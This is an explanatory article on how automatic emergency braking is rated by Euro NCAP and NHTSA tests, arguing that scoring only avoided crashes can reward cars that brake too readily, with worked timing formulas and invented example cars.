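# Braking tests that can reward oversensitive cars, and how to check what a safety test measures

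## Automatic emergency braking and the tests that rate it

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a system that brakes a car when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. By December 2026 carmakers had met a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS is a research body funded by American insurers, and also a rating programme, which scores new cars for buyers. Rating programmes grade AEB mainly by driving a car at a dummy on a test track and measuring whether the car hits it and at what speed.

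Such a grade can miss unnecessary braking. Suppose two cars stop short of the dummy in every run and earn the same score. On the motorway, one passes under an overhead sign without slowing, while the other brakes hard for the sign with a lorry close behind. The first car is safer, but their identical scores don't reflect this.

The two cars are invented, but real vehicles do brake for signs. Drivers of Freightliner Cascadia heavy trucks complained of sudden braking to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the United States agency that writes car safety rules and investigates defects. Some said it happened as they approached bridges and overhead signs, the trade news site Trucking Dive reported.

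### From sensor to brake

Most AEB systems use a camera behind the windscreen, and many add a radar unit at the front of the car. A few also have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the signals into a list of objects, sorts them into types such as car, cyclist and pedestrian, and tracks each one to estimate its position, speed and direction. It then predicts whether each object's path will meet the car's.

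That prediction depends mainly on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if the car and whatever is in its path keep the same speed and direction. A car at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so a stationary dummy 50 metres ahead is three seconds away. As the time runs down, the system usually warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing and the estimated danger passes a threshold the maker has set, the software applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, it can add force.

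Every step here relies on an estimate, which can be wrong in either direction. A missed activation is a failure to brake, or to brake in time, when a collision is imminent. A false activation is automatic braking when no collision is imminent. Drivers and newspapers call this "phantom braking", but they use the phrase loosely. The best-known case, which involved about 695,000 Teslas, concerned adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a set gap to the car in front. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) treats that fault as separate from AEB.

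### One run on the track

Euro NCAP, the main European rating programme, publishes its procedure in full. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a daylight run in which an adult pedestrian walks out from the near side of the road at 5 km/h as a car approaches at 60 km/h.

The laboratory starts with a new car. If the maker asks, staff first drive it for up to 100 km in ordinary traffic to calibrate the sensors. They load it with 200 kg, including the test driver and instruments, and set any adjustable braking or warning setting to its middle position. They make up to ten low-speed runs to confirm that the system works. The pedestrian is a dummy with jointed legs, soft enough for a car to hit, and a moving platform carries it across the track.

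The test surface must be dry and almost level, the wind must be light, and there must be no manhole covers or reflective studs near the car's path that might disturb the sensors. Nothing in the background may have an outline like the target's. The car may not pass under overhead signs, bridges or gantries during the test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, generally known as FMVSS 127, imposes the same ban on American tests.

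These restrictions make sense because a stray radar echo from a gantry could make one laboratory's results differ from another's. But because the ban keeps overhead signs off the track, the test cannot show whether a car brakes for them, which is how the two cars in the motorway example differ.

During the approach, a robot steers and a robot or the test driver works the accelerator. The car's speed may exceed 60 km/h by at most 1 km/h and may not fall below it. Its path may stray by at most 5 cm, and the dummy must keep within 0.2 km/h of its walking pace. The laboratory times the car and dummy so that, without braking, the car would hit the dummy at a chosen point across its front. The run counts only if all these values stay in range until the system activates. Once automatic braking has reduced the speed by 5 km/h, the robot or driver releases the accelerator, since a pressed pedal could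 override the system, and nobody touches the brake.

Instruments log the position, speed and acceleration of both car and dummy at least 100 times a second, with speed accurate to 0.1 km/h and position to 3 cm. The laboratory determines when braking began by finding the first moment the car decelerates at more than 3 m/s², then tracing the record back to when its deceleration passed 1 m/s². The run ends when the car stops, the car touches the dummy, or the dummy has left the car's path.

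The result is an impact speed, which Euro NCAP converts into a colour. In a test at 60 km/h, no impact is green, an impact at up to 10 km/h is yellow, up to 20 is orange, up to 30 is brown, and anything faster is red. A car can therefore hit the dummy and still earn some of the points.

The maker predicts a colour for each cell in a large grid of speeds and impact points, and the laboratory tests a few cells that Euro NCAP picks at random. For an adult walking in daylight, it tests three cells from the standard part of the grid and two from a harder, extended part. To pass, the car must do at least as well as the maker predicted, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. Random selection makes it hard to prepare a car for a few known runs. But every cell involves an imminent collision, so the grid does not test for false activation. Euro NCAP handles that separately, chiefly through a dossier that it requires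 from the makers of cars that shed a lot of speed.

FMVSS 127 has no colour ratings and requires the car to warn the driver and then brake enough to avoid touching the target. In the daylight test of a pedestrian crossing with nothing blocking the view, the tester may run the car at any speed from 10 to 60 km/h. The standard also includes two false-activation tests, in which the car should not brake.

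### Ratings, rules and defect investigations

Safety ratings have no legal force, so a maker can still sell a car that scores badly. The pressure to do better comes from buyers and rivals' advertising. Euro NCAP rates cars in Europe. In the United States, NHTSA runs the New Car Assessment Program and IIHS gives its own awards. Each programme decides what to count. For its 2025 awards, IIHS (2025) counted a test of braking for pedestrians but not its newer test of braking for other vehicles.

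FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is a legal minimum, so once it takes effect it will be illegal to sell new light vehicles that fail it. The regulation sets that date at 1 September 2029 for large makers, but on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving it to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed current systems struggling to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. In the same notice, the agency asked the public for data on false activations.

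Unlike a test, a defect investigation starts with problems on the road in cars that people already own. In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation collects complaints, demands records from the maker and can press for a recall. The Freightliner complaints led to a preliminary evaluation in May 2023, which the office upgraded in October 2025 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 250,000 trucks. By then investigators had reviewed 347 separate reports, 24 of them involving a crash, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). They also found that trucks of the same models and years with a different supplier's braking system had a significantly lower rate of claims. This points to the design of the system more than to the drivers or the roads, but it is not yet a finding of a defect.

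Investigations can also end with no action, as the Tesla investigation did in June 2026. In France, the Transport Ministry is looking into possible software or sensor faults, and eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint (Topalidou, 2026, *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'*).

In May 2026, this route led to a recall of 421,078 Hyundais, most of them Tucson SUVs, for unintended braking. Hyundai began investigating in January 2025, after an owner complained, and reproduced the fault in its own fleet that June. NHTSA's defect office made an inquiry in September. Hyundai first proposed a service campaign, but decided on a full recall after feedback from the agency.

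In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai described the camera software as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes, which meant it could brake earlier than drivers expected. The company had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a following vehicle rear-ended a Hyundai. It estimated that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The repair was new software with different timing.

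### What a score stands for

Rating programmes cannot wait several years to count the crashes that each new model prevents, so they score cars on a test track and use the score as a proxy for safety on the road. Any proxy should be judged by how closely it follows the thing it stands in for. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the standard account of the idea in 1955, with personality and ability tests in mind.

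Construct validity is easy to confuse with precision. Robots that hold a car within 5 cm of a line help two laboratories get the same result, but that agreement is not evidence that the result measures safety. If safety means fewer people hurt, then missed activations and false activations both count against a car. A test in which every run ends at a dummy can reveal only the missed ones.

A car that occasionally brakes for nothing may still prevent far more harm than it causes, so a false activation isn't necessarily a sign of a bad system. Below, a car is oversensitive only if its threshold for braking is so low that the extra false activations reduce safety more than the extra true ones improve it.

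Proxies also tend to get worse with use. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote about attempts to steer the British economy through the money supply. Statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down once policymakers relied on them. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", and this became known as Goodhart's law. Most people now quote the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern applied to the auditing of British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is more sweeping, but a braking score may lose some of its value under pressure and still be well worth having.

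Under Goodhart's law, a score can mislead in at least three ways, and only one of them, deliberate cheating, requires bad intent. In the standard example of cheating, American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. The equivalent in braking would be a car that recognised the test dummy and braked more readily for it than for a person. Euro NCAP forbids makers to alter the set-up of a test and can send their staff off the site for trying, but this rule does not prevent cheating by the car's software.

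Engineers tune a car to a test by reading the published procedure and adjusting the car until it does well. This is not deceitful, because the car behaves the same way on the road as on the track, and it is often what the test's designers wanted. Tuning becomes a problem when the test differs from the road. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings in a crash test that struck the driver's side of the front, and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The makers had improved the side that IIHS tested, which made drivers safer, but the rating was a poor guide to passenger protection.

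A team that has never looked at a rating procedure might also set a low threshold, believing in good faith that early braking is safest. If the test cannot penalise needless braking, it will rate that team's car above a better-balanced one. Enforcement can address cheating but not tuning or honest error, which call for a better test.

Nobody has documented a production car that earned its rating by braking too readily. The recalled 2025 Hyundai Tucson was highly rated and braked too early for some drivers, but the public record does not connect the two. IIHS's *2025 Top Safety Picks* lists the Tucson with the higher of its two awards, which requires an acceptable or good result in the pedestrian braking test. Hyundai's account of the defect does not mention a rating, and the repair changed how the car responds to the vehicle in front, which the award did not count.

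## How a car decides when to brake

An error at any step between the sensors and the brakes can cause a false activation or a missed one. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, but Betschinske and Peters (2025) describe a simplified system in full in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. They built it to be easy to follow rather than to perform well.

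### From detection to braking

The software must first detect an object. In Betschinske and Peters's model, an imaginary sensor covers a 60-degree arc out to 200 metres and never makes a mistake. Real sensors make errors of two kinds. A stray radar reflection can create a "ghost" object on an empty road, and the car may brake for it. A camera can also miss a pedestrian in the dark, and if no sensor detects the pedestrian, the car does not brake, because no later step can recover the missing object.

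Most systems then classify the object. A car may brake needlessly if its software mistakes a roadside post for a person, or fail to brake if it mistakes a person for a post. When NHTSA proposed testing cars at night with a motionless pedestrian dummy, MEMA, a trade group for parts suppliers, said it expected the test to make cars more likely to brake for other stationary things beside the road. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 document in which NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, describes this comment and the agency's decision to keep the test. All six of the 2023 models NHTSA had tested met the requirement in daylight and with main-beam headlights, but only three did so with dipped headlights.

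Many carmakers reduce such errors by combining the signals of several sensors, which is called sensor fusion. If the software brakes only when both camera and radar detect an object, it ignores most false detections, but also any real object that one of them misses. Fusion also takes time. Bosch, a braking-system supplier, told NHTSA that in its own tests the sensors did not reliably agree on an obstacle early enough once the car reached about 75 km/h.

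The car next predicts where it and the object will go. Betschinske and Peters's software repeats this calculation 25 times a second. It projects each road user's path over the next five seconds, using a constant acceleration and rate of turn, and predicts a collision wherever two paths touch. Honda gave NHTSA an example of how a prediction can fail. A road bends to the left, and a car is parked on the right, straight ahead of the approaching driver. Software that extends the driver's path in a straight line will predict a crash, although the driver is about to follow the bend. NHTSA replied that a system able to detect the shape of the road would not brake, and that the system would receive more data as the car got closer.

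Pedestrians are harder to predict than parked cars. Mitsubishi pointed to pedestrians who seem about to step into the road and then stop because a car is coming. If the car brakes whenever someone seems about to step out, it brakes for many who would have stopped, but if it brakes only after they step out, it brakes too late for those who don't stop.

Betschinske and Peters ran their system on drone recordings of real traffic. In 35,961 km of motorway driving it never called for braking, partly because motorway traffic flows evenly. Simple assumptions about motion work poorly at intersections, where people turn and cross, and there the system called for braking 169 times in 602 km, or about once every 3.6 km. Some of those calls may have been justified, but few drivers would put up with a car that braked so often.

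Once the software has predicted a collision, it must estimate the danger. Time to collision is the most common measure, but *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) lists several others. Time-to-brake, for example, is the time left before braking can no longer prevent the crash. Another approach is to calculate every remaining way to avoid the crash, by steering, braking or accelerating, and to brake only when there is none. All these measures depend on estimates of distance and speed, so the car brakes early if the software overestimates the closing speed and late if it underestimates it.

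Finally, the software compares the danger with its threshold. A longer time to collision means less danger, so a system that brakes at 2 seconds has a lower threshold than one that waits until 1 second. Betschinske and Peters's system brakes moderately when the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds, values they took from a 2009 commercial system. The system must also predict a collision for more than 0.3 seconds before it acts. This filters out brief false detections, but a car at 60 km/h travels another 5 metres during the delay.

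*Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives 2 seconds as a typical threshold and describes a design that brakes earlier on slippery roads, where a car needs longer to stop.

### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

A car's stopping distance limits the choice of threshold, because a car that brakes too late will hit the object however good its sensors are. Suppose a car approaches a stationary object at *v* metres per second and can decelerate at *a* metres per second squared. It needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and its average speed while stopping is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. To avoid contact, it must therefore start braking by the time it is that distance from the object, when the time to collision at speed *v* is *v*/(2*a*) seconds.

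Steering follows a different formula. A car that accelerates sideways at *b* metres per second squared moves *bt*²/2 metres to the side in *t* seconds, so it needs √(2*y*/*b*) seconds to move *y* metres to the side, whatever its forward speed.

The illustrative figures below are for hard braking on a dry road (*a* = 9), a sharp swerve (*b* = 5) and a sideways move of 1.8 metres, roughly the width of a car. They don't account for whether the next lane is free.

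| Speed | Stopping distance | Last moment to brake | The same, with a 0.3 s delay | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 6.9 m | 0.62 s | 0.92 s | 0.85 s |
| 55 km/h | 13.0 m | 0.85 s | 1.15 s | 0.85 s |
| 80 km/h | 27.4 m | 1.23 s | 1.53 s | 0.85 s |
| 100 km/h | 42.9 m | 1.54 s | 1.84 s | 0.85 s |

Without any delay, the last moment to brake and the last moment to steer clear coincide near 55 km/h. Below that speed, a car can wait until steering has become useless and still stop in time. Above it, a car can avoid contact by braking only if it starts while the driver could still steer clear. At 100 km/h, the driver can still steer clear for 0.69 seconds, or 19 metres, after the car has to start braking. If the object ahead is moving away at a steady speed, *v* is the difference between the two speeds, so the first row applies to a car doing 100 km/h behind a lorry doing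 60.

The crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about 71 km/h with a gentler swerve of 3 metres per second squared. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' trade group, used an older NHTSA study to estimate it at about 35 km/h and 0.61 seconds. The group added that drivers usually begin to brake or steer more than 1.7 seconds before impact.

Real systems also need time to react. For a car at 120 km/h, *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites 170 milliseconds to sense the need for braking, with an error of about 50 milliseconds, and 200 milliseconds to apply the brakes. The table rounds the total down to 0.3 seconds because the car already slows a little while brake pressure builds. If only braking is delayed, the crossing point falls from 55 to about 36 km/h. A swerve also takes time to build up, so the true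 figure is probably between the two.

A carmaker can compensate for slow hardware by having the car brake at a longer time to collision, but the software then has to decide on weaker evidence. A simulation study described in the same review found that cars avoided more pedestrian crashes when their systems reacted faster and when they braked at a longer time to collision. The review also warns that braking at too long a time to collision makes a system "hypersensitive", but reacting faster does not carry that risk.

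Makers who want to limit false activations often have the car wait before braking. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) describes a system for junctions that also uses radio messages between vehicles. The system brakes only once the distance to the crash has shrunk to the stopping distance and the driver can no longer steer away, and it does not brake while the driver is accelerating hard. The stopping and steering conditions are compatible at low speed, but at speeds where stopping takes more distance than steering away, the car can no longer stop in time once the driver can no longer steer clear.

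*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulated several rules for when a car approaching a cyclist should brake. Under one rule, the car braked hard only when neither it nor the cyclist could swerve out of the way. Another rule ignored what the cyclist might do, so the car could brake earlier.

Honda told NHTSA that AEB should step in only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable, and as late as possible. A system that brakes this late may still hit the obstacle at high speed, though more slowly than if it had not braked. In the FMVSS 127 track tests, a car must avoid a stationary vehicle from speeds up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. At 80 km/h, under the table's assumptions, it must start braking at least 1.23 seconds before it would hit the vehicle. Full braking at 0.6 seconds, as in the 2009 system, could by itself prevent a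 collision only at speeds up to about 39 km/h. Carmakers and NHTSA disagree about whether braking earlier will cause more false activations.

Warnings have to come earlier still, since the driver needs time to respond. NHTSA worked through an example in which an adult walks into the path of a car that is travelling at 60 km/h and brakes at 0.7 g (about 7 metres per second squared). To stop in time, the car must start braking 1.21 seconds before it would hit the pedestrian. NHTSA calculated that the pedestrian would then be about 2.9 metres to the side of the car, in the strip between the pavement and the traffic lane. That seems too far, because it counts the distance walked during the 2.4 seconds the car takes to stop. The test times the dummy to meet an unbraked car, so only 1.21 seconds of walking remain and the distance is about 1.2 metres.

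The agency's argument still holds after the correction. To warn the driver one second earlier, a car would have to do so when the pedestrian was 1.4 metres further away, and someone at that distance may well stop at the kerb. NHTSA gave the risk of false alerts as one reason for not adding a test in which the driver brakes for a pedestrian after a warning.

### Porsche and the pedestrian at the edge

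Porsche's objection concerned pedestrians whom the car would hit with the outer part of its front. In some FMVSS 127 tests, the point of impact is a quarter of the way across the front. A driver can avoid such a pedestrian by turning the wheel slightly, so steering still works much closer to the pedestrian than braking does. Porsche expected that cars would brake hard for people the driver had already seen and planned to steer around. It added that pedestrians at the edge are harder to detect and predict.

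The formulas support Porsche on the timing. Ignoring the pedestrian's own movement, a car 1.8 metres wide needs to move about 0.75 metres sideways to avoid a person 0.6 metres wide. That takes 0.55 seconds, and braking takes longer at any speed above about 35 km/h. The conflict therefore arises at ordinary town speeds.

Porsche said that its customers would often perceive such braking as a false activation. Whether it is false depends on what makes braking necessary, and Betschinske and Peters found three answers in the research literature. Some researchers ask whether the driver would have expected the car to brake, others whether the danger exceeded some objective level, and others whether a collision would have happened without braking. If the driver was about to steer around a pedestrian, braking was unnecessary by the first and third criteria but may well have been necessary by the second.

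NHTSA was not persuaded. It replied that swerving can be more dangerous than braking in lane, particularly in a city, because the safety of a swerve depends on how the car handles and who else is nearby. It also noted that makers may weaken or cancel automatic braking when the driver makes an emergency steering movement, provided the car still passes the tests. This helps only drivers who are already turning the wheel, whereas Porsche had raised the case of a driver who intends to turn it half a second later.

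For evidence about drivers, NHTSA relied on an experiment that Porsche itself had cited. Researchers launched an obstacle into the path of drivers who had a free lane beside them. When it appeared 1.5 seconds before impact, 43% of the drivers only braked, 57% braked and steered, and none only steered. At 2.5 seconds, 72% only braked. NHTSA concluded that drivers prefer to brake in an emergency, but more than half of those with the least time also steered. Because the obstacle surprised all the drivers, the experiment provides good evidence about inattentive drivers, for whom AEB mainly exists, but little about a driver who has been watching the pedestrian all along.

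### Mobileye and the 12-metre gap

Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver assistance, objected that a test with two moving cars was unrealistic. Both cars travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g. Mobileye pointed out that 12 metres at this speed is a gap of only about half a second, whereas research at ten sites had found a median gap of 1.74 seconds.

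The test is hard but physically possible to pass. If the front car immediately brakes at 0.5 g and the car behind does not brake, they collide after about 2.2 seconds. To avoid this, a following car that can brake at 9 metres per second squared must reach full braking within about 1.5 seconds. At that moment the gap is 6.6 metres, the closing speed is 26 km/h and the time to collision, which assumes steady speeds, is 0.9 seconds. At that closing speed, the formula for a stationary object would allow the car to wait until the time to collision fell to 0.4 seconds. Software that used this formula would brake too late, because the front car is still slowing down.

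The software therefore has to estimate quickly how hard the car in front is braking. After half a second, a car braking at 0.5 g has lost about 9 km/h, and one braking gently at 0.2 g has lost about 4 km/h. Waiting that long to tell them apart uses up a third of the available time, but if the software assumes hard braking, it may brake hard whenever the driver in front touches the brake pedal. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian similarly told NHTSA that to brake earlier, a system must look further ahead in space and time, which makes its estimate of a collision less accurate.

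NHTSA answered that a car 12 metres behind another at 80 km/h is already close to a crash, and that even an attentive driver would struggle if the front car braked hard. One of the six 2023 models it tested avoided contact in all five runs of the hardest version of the test, at 80 km/h with the front car braking at 0.5 g, and another avoided it in two of five. The agency said makers must decide which activations are false when the front car brakes more gently, and that it would treat false activations that create an unreasonable risk as a defect.

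Mobileye's median doesn't show that the test is bad, since an emergency test has good reason to include people who follow too closely. NHTSA's runs don't settle the matter either, because they show only that at least one car on sale could brake in time when the driver in front braked hard, not what that car does when the driver in front slows a little. Mobileye has since become more confident. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System*, a spokesperson said that carmakers could meet the standard with Mobileye's cameras and a software update, with few false alerts. This is a supplier describing its own product, but it suggests that better software can ease some of the difficulty.

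### The detection curve

Better software can help because how often a car brakes wrongly depends on both the threshold and how well the system distinguishes danger from harmless traffic. Engineers separate the two by drawing a curve. The vertical axis shows the detection rate, the share of imminent collisions for which the car brakes in time. The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless situations in which it brakes anyway. Each threshold gives one point, and together the points show every combination of the two rates that the system can achieve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the car never brakes, to the top right, where it always brakes.

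Suppose that software gives each situation a danger score. Scores average 0 for harmless situations and 3 for dangerous ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the car brakes when the score is above a threshold of 2.5, it brakes in 69% of dangerous situations and 0.6% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 moves the car along its curve of detections against false alarms, raising detections to 93% and false alarms to 6.7%.

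Now suppose a better sensor raises the average score of dangerous situations to 4. With the threshold back at 2.5, the car detects 93% of them, and its false-alarm rate is still 0.6%. The whole curve has moved, so the car detects as large a share of dangerous situations as it did with the lower threshold, without any extra false alarms.

These numbers are invented, and a real car would need a far lower false-alarm rate. If it met 10,000 harmless situations for every dangerous one, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 needless stops for each dangerous situation. This is why makers have traditionally accepted some missed activations. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes AEB as tuned for an extremely low rate of false positives, which leads to more false negatives. According to NHTSA, makers limit false activations mainly by "detuning" their systems at higher speeds, which amounts to raising the threshold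 for braking at those speeds.

*Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), a study of collision alerts for vehicles connected by radio, found that alerting at a longer time to collision produced more false positives. The study describes these as a necessary tradeoff for reliable detection. That is true of one system with fixed equipment, but it need not hold when a maker replaces the equipment.

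*Vision Zero* proposes changing how the car brakes instead of changing the curve. If a car brakes early but gently, a mistake is less likely to jolt the driver or surprise whoever is behind, so the maker can set a lower threshold. But the software has to predict further ahead. According to the timing formula, a car travelling at 60 km/h must start braking 2.1 seconds before impact if it slows at 4 metres per second squared, compared with 0.9 seconds if it brakes hard.

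NHTSA's case for strict tests depends on carmakers improving their systems to miss fewer hazards without braking falsely more often. The agency noted that a Toyota system with a longer sensor range than its predecessor had done best in earlier tests. It also found that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided every pedestrian dummy and every stationary or slower-moving car. It concluded from these results that carmakers could meet the standard without excessive false activations, given enough time. Its administrator was less optimistic in November 2026, saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to NHTSA.

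The Corolla's results fit the agency's argument but cannot confirm it, because they show only how often the car avoided a collision, which is the vertical axis. A maker can raise that figure with a better sensor or simply with a lower threshold. Telling the two apart requires measuring how often the car brakes when nothing is wrong.

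## Why a score based on avoided crashes can reward braking too readily

NHTSA's updated rating checks for needless braking in 2 of its 36 test conditions. In the other 34, a collision is imminent, and the car passes if it does not touch the target. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) lists 19 conditions in which nobody presses the brake pedal, to test whether the car brakes by itself. In the other 17, a robot presses the pedal moderately, as a driver might, to test whether the car adds the extra force needed.

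| Situation | Car brakes by itself | Car adds to the driver's braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 5 runs, 40 to 80 km/h | 4 runs, 70 to 100 km/h |
| Car ahead at a steady 20 km/h | 5 runs, 40 to 80 km/h | 4 runs, 70 to 100 km/h |
| Car ahead brakes | 8 runs, 50 or 80 km/h | 8 runs, 50 or 80 km/h |
| Steel plate on the road, no hazard | 1 run, 80 km/h | 1 run, 80 km/h |

The laboratory makes one run in each condition and stops testing at the first contact. A model must pass all 36 runs to earn a tick for AEB on NHTSA's website. The agency had suggested a pass mark of about two-thirds, which BMW and Honda considered reasonable. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, replied that with so few runs even one failure was too many, and NHTSA agreed.

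A car must pass every test to earn the tick, so one that brakes firmly for the steel plate fails even if it avoids every collision. But the steel-plate run tests for only that one mistake, and a car that brakes for overhead signs can still earn the tick. Few cars have failed the run. NHTSA found that no car with a camera, alone or combined with radar, had failed it since the agency began rating AEB on 2017 models.

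The ticks for pedestrian braking have no veto. A car earns one tick over 36 runs in daylight and another over 34 runs in darkness. Every run has a dummy in the car's path or about to enter it.

The same notice limits when other driver aids may intervene. Blind-spot intervention steers or brakes to stop a driver from moving into an occupied lane, and in 4 of its 12 test conditions the car must not intervene. A lane-keeping system fails if it warns or steers while the car is still in its lane and more than 0.75 metres from the line. The braking tests set no earliest moment for intervening, so a car that brakes long before it needs to can do as well as one that brakes just in time.

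When the robot presses the pedal, the rules favour an early warning. The robot brakes one second after the car warns the driver, so if the warning comes half a second sooner, the robot's braking does too. Toyota and Intel objected that in the hardest runs, with a gap of 12 metres, the car might have to give the warning before the car in front had begun to brake. NHTSA answered that four of the six models it tested had avoided contact at 80 km/h with the front car braking at 0.5 g. In the steel-plate runs, a needless warning does not count against the car because only braking is assessed.

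NHTSA postponed these rules from model year 2026 to 2027 after the carmakers' trade group asked for more time (*New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice*, 2025). The start does not seem to have moved again, since NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, from September 2026, lists AEB among the technologies evaluated for 2027 models. The two-year delay that NHTSA proposed in November applies to the legal standard, not the rating. A separate rating for crash-avoidance technology may arrive a year later than planned, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

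Carmakers seem to respond to ticks. Fewer than 5% of vehicles met the older criteria for automatic braking when NHTSA adopted them, compared with over 80% of 2023 models. The agency credits the rating, but makers had also pledged to fit automatic braking over the same period, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

### Points instead of a pass mark

Euro NCAP awards points, so a car can fail part of the test and still score well. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how the 2026 programme divides the points for frontal collisions. About 80% come from a standard range of crash situations, and about 10% come from an extended range, with higher speeds or a smaller overlap between the car and the target. The last 10% come from repeating standard situations with variations, such as a different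 braking pattern by the car in front.

The designers warn of a different weakness, which is that a system tuned to a few exact test conditions may score highly but do worse when the conditions change slightly. They therefore test more conditions. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases and now has eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact.

More variety makes it harder to tune a car to particular runs, but it does not discourage a low threshold for braking. All three shares of the points come from situations where a collision is imminent, and a car that brakes readily for everything should cope well with unfamiliar versions of them. Variety may therefore favour an oversensitive car over one tuned to particular runs. This follows from the scoring rules, but nobody has shown it happening in Euro NCAP's results.

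The two programmes also give makers different incentives to avoid a light touch, which loses a car a few points at Euro NCAP but the tick at NHTSA. One car in NHTSA's research on twelve models from 2021 and 2022 was in that position. It passed every run with the driver braking and 16 of 18 without. In one of the other two, it hit the car in front at less than 10 km/h, and the laboratory then skipped the last, harder run. NHTSA expected "minor changes to the system's software" to give the car a perfect record.

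The agency did not say what those changes would be. They could be a better estimate of how hard the car in front is braking or a slightly lower braking threshold, and the maker would earn the same tick either way. Once a car avoids contact in every run, though, neither programme gives it more credit for lowering the threshold further and braking even earlier.

### The word "imminent"

FMVSS 127, the legal standard, originally required a car on the track to brake "when a collision with a lead vehicle is imminent" and to avoid hitting that vehicle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to define "imminent". In its November response to this and other petitions, NHTSA (2024) deleted the phrase from the track test for vehicles ahead instead of defining the word. The equivalent test for pedestrians had never contained the phrase.

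NHTSA deleted the word "imminent" to clarify that the test checks for contact, not when the brakes come on. The deletion did not change how laboratories run the test. Manufacturers may choose when the car brakes, as long as their choice is not "clearly erroneous". The word remains in a separate requirement to fit a system that brakes when a collision is imminent, but no track test checks that requirement.

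Leaving the timing of braking open means that a car can begin braking before a collision is imminent, which is what makes an activation false, and still pass the crash tests. Only the false-activation tests and NHTSA's powers over defects guard against this. There is still a reasonable case for leaving the timing open, because cars differ in how fast their brakes respond, and a fixed moment could rule out a design that brakes early and gently.

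### Two invented cars

Some invented figures show when this matters. Car A avoids 18 of 20 test crashes and brakes falsely once every 100,000 km. Car B avoids all 20 but brakes falsely once every 5,000 km. Suppose each car meets two real emergencies in a million kilometres and does as well on the road as on the track, and that one in 500 false activations causes a crash.

| Over a million kilometres | Car A | Car B |
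|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Crashes not prevented | 0.2 | 0 |
| False activations | 10 | 200 |
| Crashes caused by false activations | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Total crashes | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Share of crash-preventing activations | 15% | 1% |

Car B gets the better score even though it has 0.18 more crashes than car A. It prevents an extra 0.2 crashes, but its 190 extra false activations cause 0.38. It is oversensitive compared with car A by the definition used here. It would lose NHTSA's tick only if it braked for a steel plate.

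Which car is safer depends on how often a false activation causes a crash. Car B brakes falsely 950 more times for each extra crash it prevents (190 divided by 0.2), so the cars are equally safe if one false activation in 950 causes a crash. If the true figure is one in 5,000, car B is safer, even though 99% of its braking is unnecessary. The last row of the table is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself, and a better measure of how annoying a car is.

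Counting crashes also treats them all as equally bad. If the emergencies involve pedestrians and the false activations lead to dented bumpers, each crash that car A fails to prevent might do ten times as much harm as one that car B causes. Car A's total harm is then 2.02 units and car B's is 0.40, and car B does less harm unless more than one false activation in 95 causes a crash. NHTSA's estimates show that injury risk depends heavily on who gets hit. A pedestrian struck at no more than 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% chance of a minor injury, compared with about 22% in a rear-end crash with a speed difference of 10 mph.

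The weighting can also go the other way. Car A may have braked hard in both the tests it failed and only nudged the target. If such a crash does half as much harm as a lorry running into the back of a car that has stopped for no reason, the break-even moves to one in 1,900. Euro NCAP's colours at least separate a nudge from a serious impact, which a test that records only contact can't do.

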